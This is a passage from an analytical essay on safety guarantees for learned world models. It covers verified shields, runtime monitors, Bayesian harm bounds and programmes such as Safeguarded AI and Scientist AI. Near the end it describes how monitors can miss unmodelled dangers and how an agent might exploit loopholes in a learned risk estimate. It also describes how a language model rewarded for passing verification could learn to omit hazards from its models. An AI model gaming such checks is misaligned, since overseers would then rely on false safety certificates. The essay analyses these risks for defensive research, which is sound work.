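In another test, a neural network trained to imitate a controller produced the plans in blocks of 20 steps. ForeReach did not certify 5% of the quarter of plans closest to the data and 96% of the quarter farthest away. With 400 observations on a fixed grid, it certified 69.5% of the safe plans. Placing the same number of observations where the network's plans went raised this to 97.1%. With 50 observations in those places, it certified 69.4%, about the same as with eight times as many on the grid.

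ForeReach had an unusual advantage in these experiments because the researchers had written the equations of the "real" systems themselves, so they could calculate a valid L. The method also needs a good simulator. For the vehicle, making the simulator 1.4% worse cut the share of safe corridor plans that ForeReach certified from 98% to 50%.

### A wrong limit that passes the test

Huang and colleagues also supplied a limit L that was about 32 times too small. The model error hardly changed at the speeds in the data but rose steeply at higher speeds, so no pair of observations contradicted L, and it passed the test. ForeReach then computed a tube that was too narrow and falsely certified a plan that hit an obstacle. With measurement noise, L passed the test again, but the allowance for noise widened the tube enough that ForeReach did not certify the plan. When the researchers halved this L,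 the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

Estimating L from the data would not have helped. Three slope-estimation methods all returned 0 for an error that was flat at every observed point but rose elsewhere. The engineers have to derive L from other knowledge, such as equations of motion whose parameters they know within a range. In a simulation of this approach for the vehicle, ForeReach certified 99% of the safe corridor plans when the parameters could vary by 5% and 87% when they could vary by 20%. It issued no false certificates in either case, because the ranges included the true parameters.

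### The worst plausible hypothesis

A Bayesian approach replaces a limit on the model error with a list of hypotheses that all fit the data. One hypothesis is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could reject the correct one, so *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest danger that any credible hypothesis predicts.

Each theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that theory. One of the paper's theorems shows that when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, but only if no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. Two theories of a warehouse that differ only in an unvisited shortcut break this condition, because they predict the same observations.

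A second theorem allows such pairs and also allows the policy to change during data collection. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. The engineers rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of all theories down to and including it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains on the list, and

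true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list.

Suppose the engineers have two theories about the shortcut. "Empty" has a prior of 0.9 and predicts no crashes, while "forklifts" has a prior of 0.1 and predicts a crash on 30% of trips. Corridor runs are equally probable under both theories, so the posteriors stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however many runs the engineers record. With δ = 0.05 and α just below 0.005, both theories stay on the list. The bound for the shortcut is therefore 30%, and the verifier rejects any policy that relies on the shortcut. This bound is more informative than [0, 1], but it comes from the engineers' list and not from the data.

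If the robot does enter the shortcut, nine trips without a crash would remove the "forklifts" theory from the list. If the forklifts are real, the probability of nine such trips is 0.7⁹, or 4%, which is within the permitted 5%.

The guarantee fails if nobody thought of forklifts, because the bound is then 0. It can also fail if the engineers gave the theory a very small prior. With a prior of one in a million and the same α, "forklifts" is never on the list. A valid α would have to be below 0.00000005, but the engineers can't calculate this limit without knowing which theory is true.

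Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The expected reward of each arm depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories with equal priors, including the true one. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, and a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk was too high. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With a large α, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories.

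In that experiment, the theorem's guarantee is uninformative unless α is below 1/1,024. Adding theories usually shrinks the prior of each one, and α has to shrink with it, so the list admits more far-fetched dangers. The paper lists this excessive caution as an open problem, along with computing posteriors for realistic theories and preventing an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of the risk, which would be model exploitation again.

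### Assumptions, checks and missing data

Huang and colleagues compare six kinds of assumption by whether the observed transitions can contradict them and whether, if true, they would support a guarantee outside the data. Only two meet both criteria: that the model error is linear apart from a constant, and that it has a known Lipschitz bound. Exchangeability meets neither, because the transitions contain no information about future runs and the guarantee covers an average run instead of a particular plan. Fresh runs of the new policy can test exchangeability, but they also give the engineers data from the states in question.

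| Guarantee | Main assumption | Possible check | Result without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | The list of states and possible next states is complete, and the probabilities don't change | Look for unlisted outcomes in new runs | [0, 1], so the verifier refuses policies that depend on the missing data |
| Interval MDP with known formulas | The formulas linking the probabilities hold everywhere | See whether any parameters fit all the intervals | A narrow interval, which is wrong if the formulas fail there |
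| Conformal prediction | Calibration and deployment runs are exchangeable | Measure errors on fresh runs of the deployed policy | The same radius as in visited states |
| Weighted conformal prediction | The old policy could produce every input that the new one can | Compare the two policies' action probabilities | An infinite radius, or no guarantee if the old probability was zero |
| ForeReach | The Lipschitz bound and the noise limit are correct | Compare pairs of observations, and derive the bound from physics | A tube that widens with distance from the data |
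| Bayesian bound | The true theory is on the list with a large enough prior | See whether every theory predicts new data badly | The highest risk under any theory still on the list |

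## How can evidence be obtained from outside the loop?

Every bound for the unvisited shortcut depends on an assumption about it that more runs of the corridor policy can't test. Persistent excitation doesn't help much either, because its small random inputs rarely take the robot that far, and fresh validation runs follow the same route. The engineers need observations that the verified policy didn't select.

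### Repeating the loop behind a shield

One approach is to let each new policy collect its own data, with a program called a shield that replaces any action it can't show to be safe. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, built a system called VELM that repeats this cycle:

1. The shielded policy runs in the real environment, and VELM stores the transitions.
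2. VELM searches for a formula, made of basic arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predicts the next state. It adds a margin as large as the worst error on the stored transitions.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a neural network policy in this model.
4. VELM fits a simpler controller that imitates the network, and adjusts it until a verifier proves that every state it can reach in the model is safe.
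5. The new shield accepts the network's action only if every next state within the margin belongs to this verified set. Otherwise it uses the simple controller's action.

For example, VELM found that the next position of a cart balancing a pole is its current position plus 0.02 times its speed. Formulas like this are much easier to verify over a long run than neural networks. Fitting the model took about 9% of the computing time and building the shield about 28%. VELM saves time by refitting the model only when a real transition falls outside the predicted range.

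An earlier system, SPICE, which Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2023), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, introduced, also alternates between shielded exploration and refitting. It works backwards from the safety limit to find which actions are allowed now. In their example, a car has a speed of 0.9 and a limit of 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration a to the speed, with an error of at most 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps in the worst case, the accelerations must satisfy

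0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1 and the car can't brake, the shield reduces a₀ to 0.8.

### Safety violations during training

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other methods. CPO has no model and limits violations only on average. CSC-MBPO uses a neural network to predict whether an action will eventually lead to danger. The table gives the violations during training on the eight benchmarks where any occurred.

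| Benchmark | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road with noise | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road without noise | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had, on average, 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO. But most of the advantage over CSC-MBPO comes from two benchmarks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the route. On the other six, the reduction is only about 8% when averaged the same way. SPICE approximates its model by a linear one and looks only a few steps ahead, so it can miss dangers that develop slowly.

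VELM checks the whole run, and on ten simulated benchmarks it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also replaced fewer of the policy's actions. On the cart-pole task, for example, it replaced 12%, compared with 81% for SPICE. Its rewards were about as high as those of unrestricted learning on every benchmark except a molecular network, where it replaced 49% of the actions.

These benchmarks suit VELM because most of them follow short equations that a search over formulas can find. The engineers also write down the unsafe states in advance, so VELM only has to learn how the system moves. Forklift traffic probably doesn't follow a short formula, and the robot's state has to include the forklifts before any formula can predict them.

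### What the first cycle and the later ones can establish

Neither system has a model in the first cycle, so a random policy explores without a shield. Both papers exclude this cycle from their definition of safe exploration, and most of VELM's few violations happened during it. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse with people in it. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious model and refining it, which would require the engineers to know something about the environment beforehand.

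In later cycles, safety depends on the model. Wang and Zhu prove that the state after t steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is an upper bound on the chance, at any state and action, that the real next state falls outside the predicted range. To guarantee a risk below 0.1% at step 100, δ must be about 0.00001, and this bound must hold even in places the robot has never been.

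The loop can widen coverage, because the verified set may include unvisited places that the formula predicts are safe. The next policy may go there, and its data will correct the model if the prediction was wrong. In the shortcut, that data could come from a crash. If the formula wrongly predicts danger, the shield keeps the robot out, so the error remains. Kumar and Becker's result about rewards had the same asymmetry, in that continued learning corrects optimistic errors but can leave pessimistic ones in place.

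### Expanding a region that is already safe

Control engineers can avoid an unprotected first cycle if they already have a controller that works in a small region. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from such a controller and a Gaussian process model of the system's unknown dynamics. They also need a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If the function's value falls at every step throughout a region bounded by one of its level curves, the system can't leave that region and eventually reaches the target.

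Their algorithm finds the largest such region in which the value falls even under the worst dynamics that the model's confidence interval allows. Within that region, it picks the state and action with the widest interval, considering only those that keep the system inside. It drives the system to that state, takes the action, records what happens, updates the model and recomputes the policy and the region. In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, the region grew considerably after 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell.

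Besides a safe starting controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume limits on how fast the dynamics can change and on the RKHS norm of the model error. In the pendulum experiment, they replaced the theoretical width of the confidence interval with a constant of 2. Fiedler and colleagues later showed that this rule of thumb can cause safety violations in SafeOpt.

### Where the expansion stops

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far such a region can grow. Its model lists every possible next state for each state and action. The algorithm finds the largest zone in which the system can stay safe whichever of these next states occurs. It then explores that zone fully and deletes the next states that contradict the data or a Lipschitz bound, which may allow a larger zone.

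They prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds. It ends at an equilibrium, where more data from the zone would not let it grow. Some safe states may remain outside the zone. They also prove that growth requires an assumption such as continuity, which lets data from inside the zone rule out possibilities outside it.

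An invented example shows how the equilibrium depends on the assumed limit. A robot must be able to stop within 2 metres. Its true stopping distance in metres is half the square of its speed, so it can safely drive at up to 2 metres per second. The engineers don't know this formula, but they know that each extra metre per second adds at most 2.5 metres to the stopping distance. They test speeds in steps of 0.25 metres per second.

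At 1 metre per second they measure 0.5 metres. A speed of 1.5 metres per second then needs at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 metres, so they can try it. They measure 1.125 metres there, which allows them to try 1.75 metres per second, where they measure 1.53 metres. Their bound for 2 metres per second is then 2.16 metres, so they have to stop increasing the speed, although 2 metres per second is safe.

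With a more cautious limit of 5 metres instead of 2.5, they would stop at 1.25 metres per second. With a limit of 1 metre, which is too low, the first measurement would allow a speed of 2.5 metres per second, and the robot would need more than 3 metres to stop.

In simulated control tasks, Yang and colleagues' algorithm reached its equilibrium within a few rounds and without a violation. The theory requires a deterministic environment in which the engineers can start the system in any state. It also requires continuity, which is harder to meet in the warehouse because the crash risk jumps at the forklifts' doorway and exploration would stop there.

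### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, sets a limit on the total expected cost of unsafe behaviour. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

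SOOPER trains its main policy in a learned model, where each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over. The main policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers when doing so brings more reward. It also receives a bonus where the model's predictions are uncertain, which encourages it to collect informative data.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, its reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. This is stronger evidence than results from a simulated pendulum, but keeping expected cost within a budget does not prove that the car will never hit a tyre. The theory also assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every model the engineers consider plausible. In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty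 from disagreement within an ensemble, which can miss dangers absent from the data.

### When the most informative test is the most dangerous

The engineers could learn a lot about the forklifts from a trip through the shortcut, but the trip could cause the crash they want to prevent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error works only if every mistake can be repaired. It proposes letting an agent in a high-stakes setting ask a supervisor for help.

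Nine trips without a crash would rule out the forklifts in the two-theory example, but if the forklifts are real, at least one of those trips will very probably end in a crash. The engineers can get much of the same information by putting a camera at the shortcut. If it records 3,000 separate periods, each as long as a trip, and no forklift appears, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the chance of meeting one. This bound is valid only if the periods are independent and representative of the times when the robot will drive. The camera can't show how the robot brakes on that floor.

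A person could drive the robot through the shortcut by remote control to collect braking data. These trips would probably understate the crash risk of the robot's own policy, because a person who sees a forklift will wait. The engineers should therefore record when the person intervened, not just that the robot arrived safely.

In a simulator, the robot can crash as often as necessary. SOOPER uses one, but relies on a known limit on how much the simulator differs from reality. If nobody put forklifts in the simulator, even a million safe trips there are no evidence that the real shortcut has none.

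Engineers can also break a dangerous test into small steps that the robot can undo, such as driving one metre into the shortcut and backing out. But the robot's ability to back out in time is also a prediction, which would be wrong if a forklift arrived first. *WorldCycle* tests reversal in a video model instead of on the robot. After a sequence of actions and its exact reverse, the model should show the starting scene again, so researchers can measure its errors without recording a real outcome. This can expose drift in a long video, but a model that leaves out the forklifts could still get a perfect score.

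### Several models, each with its own proof

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with a control program and a formal proof that the program is safe if that model is right. Engineers can create candidates by changing an existing model and its proof together, for instance by letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

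At each step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate model. It then deletes the models whose predictions the result contradicts. As the list shrinks, more actions become available. An active version of the algorithm favours actions for which the models predict different results, so that it can delete wrong models sooner.

If one candidate is accurate, the algorithm never deletes it, so every action the agent takes is safe under that candidate and therefore safe in reality. The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is accurate. The algorithm will eventually identify the accurate one if, in every state, some safe action can distinguish each wrong candidate from it.

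Suppose the robot has two candidate models of the warehouse shortcut, "empty" and "a forklift every ten minutes". It must not enter the shortcut while the second is on the list, but it can wait at a distance that is safe under both. If a forklift appears, "empty" is wrong, and if none appears for ten minutes, the other model is wrong. If the second model were only "forklifts may come at any time", no amount of waiting would rule it out, and the robot would have to stay out of the shortcut.

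In a simulated cruise control task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204. The set of candidates allowed for this type of error, so the experiment tests the case that the theorem covers.

If no candidate model is accurate, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose the candidates are "empty" and "forklifts on weekdays only", but forklifts also run on Saturdays. The shortcut is safe on a Saturday under both models, so the robot may crash before any observation contradicts either of them.

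The data may also eventually contradict every candidate model. Fulton and Platzer's pseudocode allows an action if it is safe under all remaining models, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The robot would lose all its restrictions just when the engineers had learned that all their models were wrong. An implementation should treat an empty list of models as an emergency and switch to a fallback.

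### Finding errors with unlabelled video

Fulton and Platzer's candidates come from engineers, who have to think of the possible errors. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, search for errors automatically with video that shows how scenes change but doesn't record anyone's actions. They argue that a world model's own uncertainty estimates tend to share its blind spots, so they check its predictions with two other models:

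1. A model trained on video proposes several plausible future scenes.
2. An inverse model infers which action would lead from the current scene to each of them.
3. The world model predicts the result of each inferred action.
4. The agent carries out the action for which the prediction differs most from the proposed scene, and the researchers add the result to the training data.

Inferring an action can be easier than predicting a whole scene. An inverse model can infer that a robot turned left from the robot alone, whereas a world model must predict every object. In a grid-world test, researchers trained both models on scenes with six objects and tested them on scenes with up to 14. The world model became much less accurate as the number of objects grew, while the inverse model's accuracy hardly changed.

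On nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as the alternatives to train an equally good world model. Policies trained with the improved models did about 22% better. In the grid world, the method's choice of data was about as good as a choice based on the world model's true errors.

In the warehouse, the video could provide evidence from outside the loop if it came from ceiling cameras that record the shortcut whether or not the robot goes there. The video model might then generate a scene with a forklift where the world model predicts an empty passage. But the grid-world experiments don't show how well the method finds dangers that the robot's policy never encounters, because their video came from the same tasks and the same kind of behaviour as the other data.

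The method also has no safety filter. In the published algorithm, the agent always takes the action with the largest disagreement, which in the warehouse could mean driving into the forklift's path. Liu and colleagues aim to improve world models rather than certify policies. An engineer using their method for safety could report the disagreement to a person, or allow only tests that a shield accepts.

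### Checking the model while the robot works

The engineers can't find every error before deployment, but they can check the model's predictions as the robot works. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer that derives such checks from a verified model and proves them correct. Fulton and Platzer use it for their candidates. The controller monitor tests whether the proof allows a proposed action, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed change of state was possible in the model. If either check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

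With a monitor, the model only has to be right about the transitions that actually occur, and the robot tests each of them, so the engineers don't have to assume that the model is right wherever the robot might go. It can be completely wrong about the shortcut without affecting the proof's conclusion for a run that stays in the corridor.

This still assumes that the sensors measure the state well enough and that the fallback works where the model has just failed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses the first assumption by extending ModelPlex to systems whose state the sensors reveal only partly. On the second, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that engineers can verify a backup controller instead of the learned policy, which is easier if the backup is simple. Its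 method requires such a controller from the start, along with a set of states within which the controller can keep the system.

VELM's shield shows why the fallback needs separate attention. The shield chooses a substitute action by finding a verified set that contains the current state. If a model error puts the system outside all of these sets, the pseudocode doesn't specify an action.

### When the alarm comes too late

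A model monitor checks a step only after the robot has taken it. Suppose the proof assumes that braking slows the robot by at least 1 metre per second every second, and the monitor checks this every 0.1 seconds. If the robot brakes on an oil patch and slows at only a quarter of that rate, the monitor detects the error after the first 0.1 seconds of braking, provided the speed sensor is accurate enough.

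At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop on a dry floor and 8 metres on oil. If it starts braking on oil 2.1 metres from a shelf, the alarm comes almost immediately, but the robot still hits the shelf at about 1.7 metres per second.

For the alarm to be useful, the remaining distance has to be at least

vτ + v²/(2b),

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the fallback acts, and b the deceleration that the fallback can achieve on the worst floor. With b = 0.25 and τ = 0.1, the robot may drive at no more than 1 metre per second when it is 2.1 metres from a shelf. The engineers therefore pay for the fallback with slower driving even on dry floors, and they still have to assume a value for the worst floor.

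Wang and Zhu give a similar example from cruise control, where the shield sometimes has to intervene well before the car gets close to the one in front, because braking later would not be enough. A monitor can intervene early only for dangers its model includes. If the model has no forklifts and one comes round a blind corner, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the collision. A camera that detects forklifts before they reach the corner would help more than a faster check.

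Errors in probabilities also take longer to detect, because a single rare event doesn't contradict a model that allows for it. If the model predicts a crash on one trip in 1,000, an alarm set to go off after two crashes within 300 trips has about a 4% chance of going off when the model is right. It has about an 80% chance if the true rate is one in 100, but it can't go off until the robot has crashed twice. To detect the error earlier, the engineers need to monitor something that the model also predicts and that happens more often than crashes, such as a forklift coming within a few metres of the robot.

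## What does this mean for proposals to guarantee the safety of advanced AI?

Engineers can put a camera at the warehouse shortcut because they know where it is, but nobody can list everything that would need watching in an AI system that writes software, designs drugs or balances a power grid. Some researchers still want quantitative safety guarantees for such systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the family of approaches that aim to provide them "guaranteed safe AI". They argue that tests alone can't support strong guarantees for highly capable systems, because testers can miss serious failures and later conditions may differ from those in the tests.

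### The framework and its world models

A guaranteed safe system combines a specification, a world model and a verifier, the three parts used so far. Under the paper's definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

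A fitted simulator usually gives one probability distribution for what follows each action. The framework's formal definition also allows a set of distributions, much as an interval MDP does. Engineers can use a set when they have no good basis for assigning probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

The paper grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully. It doesn't grade them by the source of their data, so the last column of this table adds what a policy's own rollouts could contribute at each level.

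| Level | World model | Possible role of the policy's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | No explicit model exists to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Can determine every prediction |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which engineers can test against models from the scientific literature | Can determine the probabilities, but the literature provides an outside check |
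| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts audit in full | Can supply the numbers, but experts may notice what is missing |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Can supply facts about the starting conditions, but not the laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

A higher level doesn't automatically remove the circularity. A black-box video model trained on footage from many warehouses may include forklifts, while an audited causal model may base the shortcut's crash rate on data from a robot that never took the shortcut. But an expert who reads "crash rate 0%, based on 0 trips" in the causal model will object, whereas nobody can read that off the weights of a neural network. Auditing makes missing evidence easier to notice, but someone still has to collect it.

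At level 2, engineers can use more computing power to approximate Bayesian inference more closely. This reduces calculation errors, but it can't distinguish between theories that predict the same data, such as "empty" and "forklifts".

Level 4 is the best way to avoid relying on the policy's own data, because the laws of motion are the same in the shortcut as in the corridor. The calculations would be immense, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone isn't enough to answer every safety question. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, mechanics can be used to predict how hard a forklift would hit the robot, but not whether there is a forklift in the shortcut.

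Level 5 needs no data, but few useful claims hold in every possible world. "The controller never requests more than 1 metre per second" could hold in all of them because it concerns only the policy's output. But "The robot is never in a collision" is false in any world where a forklift hits the robot while it is parked.

### If the world departs from the model

In an online comment on the paper, Pathak objected that a guarantee relative to a world model leaves a problem if nobody knows what happens when the world deviates from the model. Pathak would prefer a guarantee like those in learning theory, which hold for any data distribution as long as it is the same in training and testing.

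The 3/n rule for direct tests gives a guarantee of this kind, but it relies on the distribution staying the same, which is also an assumption about the world. Pathak suggests that "world model" may just mean the precise assumptions behind a guarantee. In that case, the dispute is about which assumptions engineers can justify.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the related objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That seems too strong, because direct tests can support the 0.1% limit for an unchanged policy in unchanged conditions, even if nobody could have modelled the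 building.

They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. But carrying out a plan requires accurate predictions mainly about the situations it leads to, whereas a proof may have to cover every starting point. The engineers also need a model that they can check themselves, and they may not be able to check the AI system's internal model.

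Chess shows why a learned model can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays well. Suppose engineers train a network to predict which moves are legal and how each one changes the board, then use a verifier to prove that a chess program can't lose within the next four moves. The verifier checks every reply that the learned rules allow, whereas human testers would try only the attacks they thought of.

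The learned rules have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose the network is wrong about one in 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn. The opponent's next four moves can then form 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. If the positions in them resemble the random sample, the network will be wrong about the last move in 81 of them, and any of those errors could hide a checkmate. A program optimised against the learned rules might also steer towards positions where the rules are wrong.

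The source of the training data matters too. Strong chess players nearly always promote pawns to queens, so the program's own games may contain no promotion to a knight. If engineers train the network only on those games, it may treat that move as illegal, and the verifier will then miss an opponent who wins with it. Engineers can easily fix this in chess, because a computer can set up any position and try every move, but it's harder to set up every encounter with a forklift.

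Another advantage of chess is that the verifier doesn't need to predict how people play, because it can allow every legal move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in other settings the same way. The model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them. This is the best answer to Pathak's objection, because the guarantee still holds when people change their behaviour, as long as the new behaviour is in the set.

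In the warehouse, the engineers could assume that a forklift may come round a corner at any moment, at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot is driving at 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and then slows by 1 metre per second each second, it travels 0.6 metres and takes 1.1 seconds to stop. The forklift can travel 3.3 metres in that time, so the robot has to see at least 3.9 metres ahead. At a corner where it can see only 2 metres, it has to slow down to about half a metre per second.

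The engineers can prove this without any recorded forklifts, but the robot then has to slow down at every blind corner, even where no forklift ever goes. The proof also holds only if no forklift exceeds 3 metres per second, which speed limiters might ensure. And it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before a forklift reaches it. The forklift could still hit it, so the engineers have to accept a weaker specification than "no collisions".

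In more open settings, a verifier may be able to prove very little if the set includes everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend starting with narrow goals, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The model for the computer only has to describe what an attacker can do, not predict what they will do.

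### From general guarantees to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing some of these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, according to its *Funded projects* page. The original plan, from 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

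The agency also cancelled a strand of work on training specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall. Ammann cites a good precedent, an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

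Verifying software largely avoids the problem of learning a model from the policy's own behaviour. The verifier can account for every possible sequence of incoming data, as it can for every legal chess move, so the engineers don't have to learn what normal traffic looks like. They still need an accurate description of the hardware. The programme aims to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, which would require models of physical processes and people. Ammann lists the speed of that expansion as an open question, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

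Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce, so some of the planned tools are meant to help people find hidden assumptions. Dalrymple argues that during training, an AI system can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but that getting a wrong solution past a proof checker is much harder because a proof has to cover all cases. However, a proof checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the world model, not that the world model is accurate.

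The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes what proofs could do from what they can do now. It lists research priorities from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. World models with formal guarantees are among those priorities, but the paper also states that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. It adds that guarantees could be provided for just some parts of a system, which would leave people with less to control.

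### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is trying to remove one kind of feedback loop. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. Its design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. Other software can use the predictor as a guardrail for an AI agent.

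Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior for a fixed data set. The data would record most texts as "someone claimed this" instead of as facts, so the predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their goals. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects after deployment or use the predictor's own outputs to generate the training signal.

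The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the system's answer. Suppose the predictor puts the probability of harm at 0.3% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The difference in log-odds is about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among possible predictors, and that training does not favor them because it never rewards predictions for their consequences. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the paper specifies what the data-preparation step must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it.

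The theorem measures safety against the Bayesian posterior, not against the real world. If all the warehouse records in the data set come from the corridor robot, the posterior may give the same low probability of harm whether or not the robot takes the shortcut. A predictor that matches the posterior would then let the robot take the shortcut. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Their design is meant for a different problem, that of a predictor shaping the world to suit itself.

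### Certificates that change with the policy

Delgrange proposes keeping the loop but verifying the policy throughout. As the agent updated its world model, the verifier would keep recalculating how far the guarantee could be trusted. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a policy update, send the agent to collect data in critical places or have the model refined. In Delgrange's warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent had evidence about it.

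This is the right response to the shortcut, but the verifier needs to recognise missing evidence reliably. It can count visits in a small MDP, but with camera images it must use less dependable estimates, such as ensemble disagreement. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or full exploration, neither of which holds while the policy is changing.

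The proposal also covers unfamiliar surroundings. When a corridor is blocked, for example, a language model would revise the specification and write a new world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program and report any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The agent would then try a policy, collect new data and repeat the process. People could read such a program, an advantage over a black-box simulator. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow for repeated use, and that errors may grow as the model and specification drift.

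Delgrange also suggests training the language model with a reward for successful verification, which could create a new form of model exploitation. It is easier to prove that a robot is safe in a warehouse without forklifts, so this reward could teach the model to leave forklifts out of its programs. The reward would also have to depend on how well each program predicts real outcomes, including outcomes in places that the current policy avoids.

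### When deployment changes the environment

All these approaches become harder to apply when the environment responds to the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a million miles of safe driving. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer reflects current driving conditions. Song and colleagues point out that a car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Similarly, a trading system that learned from prices recorded when it wasn't trading will move prices with its own large orders.

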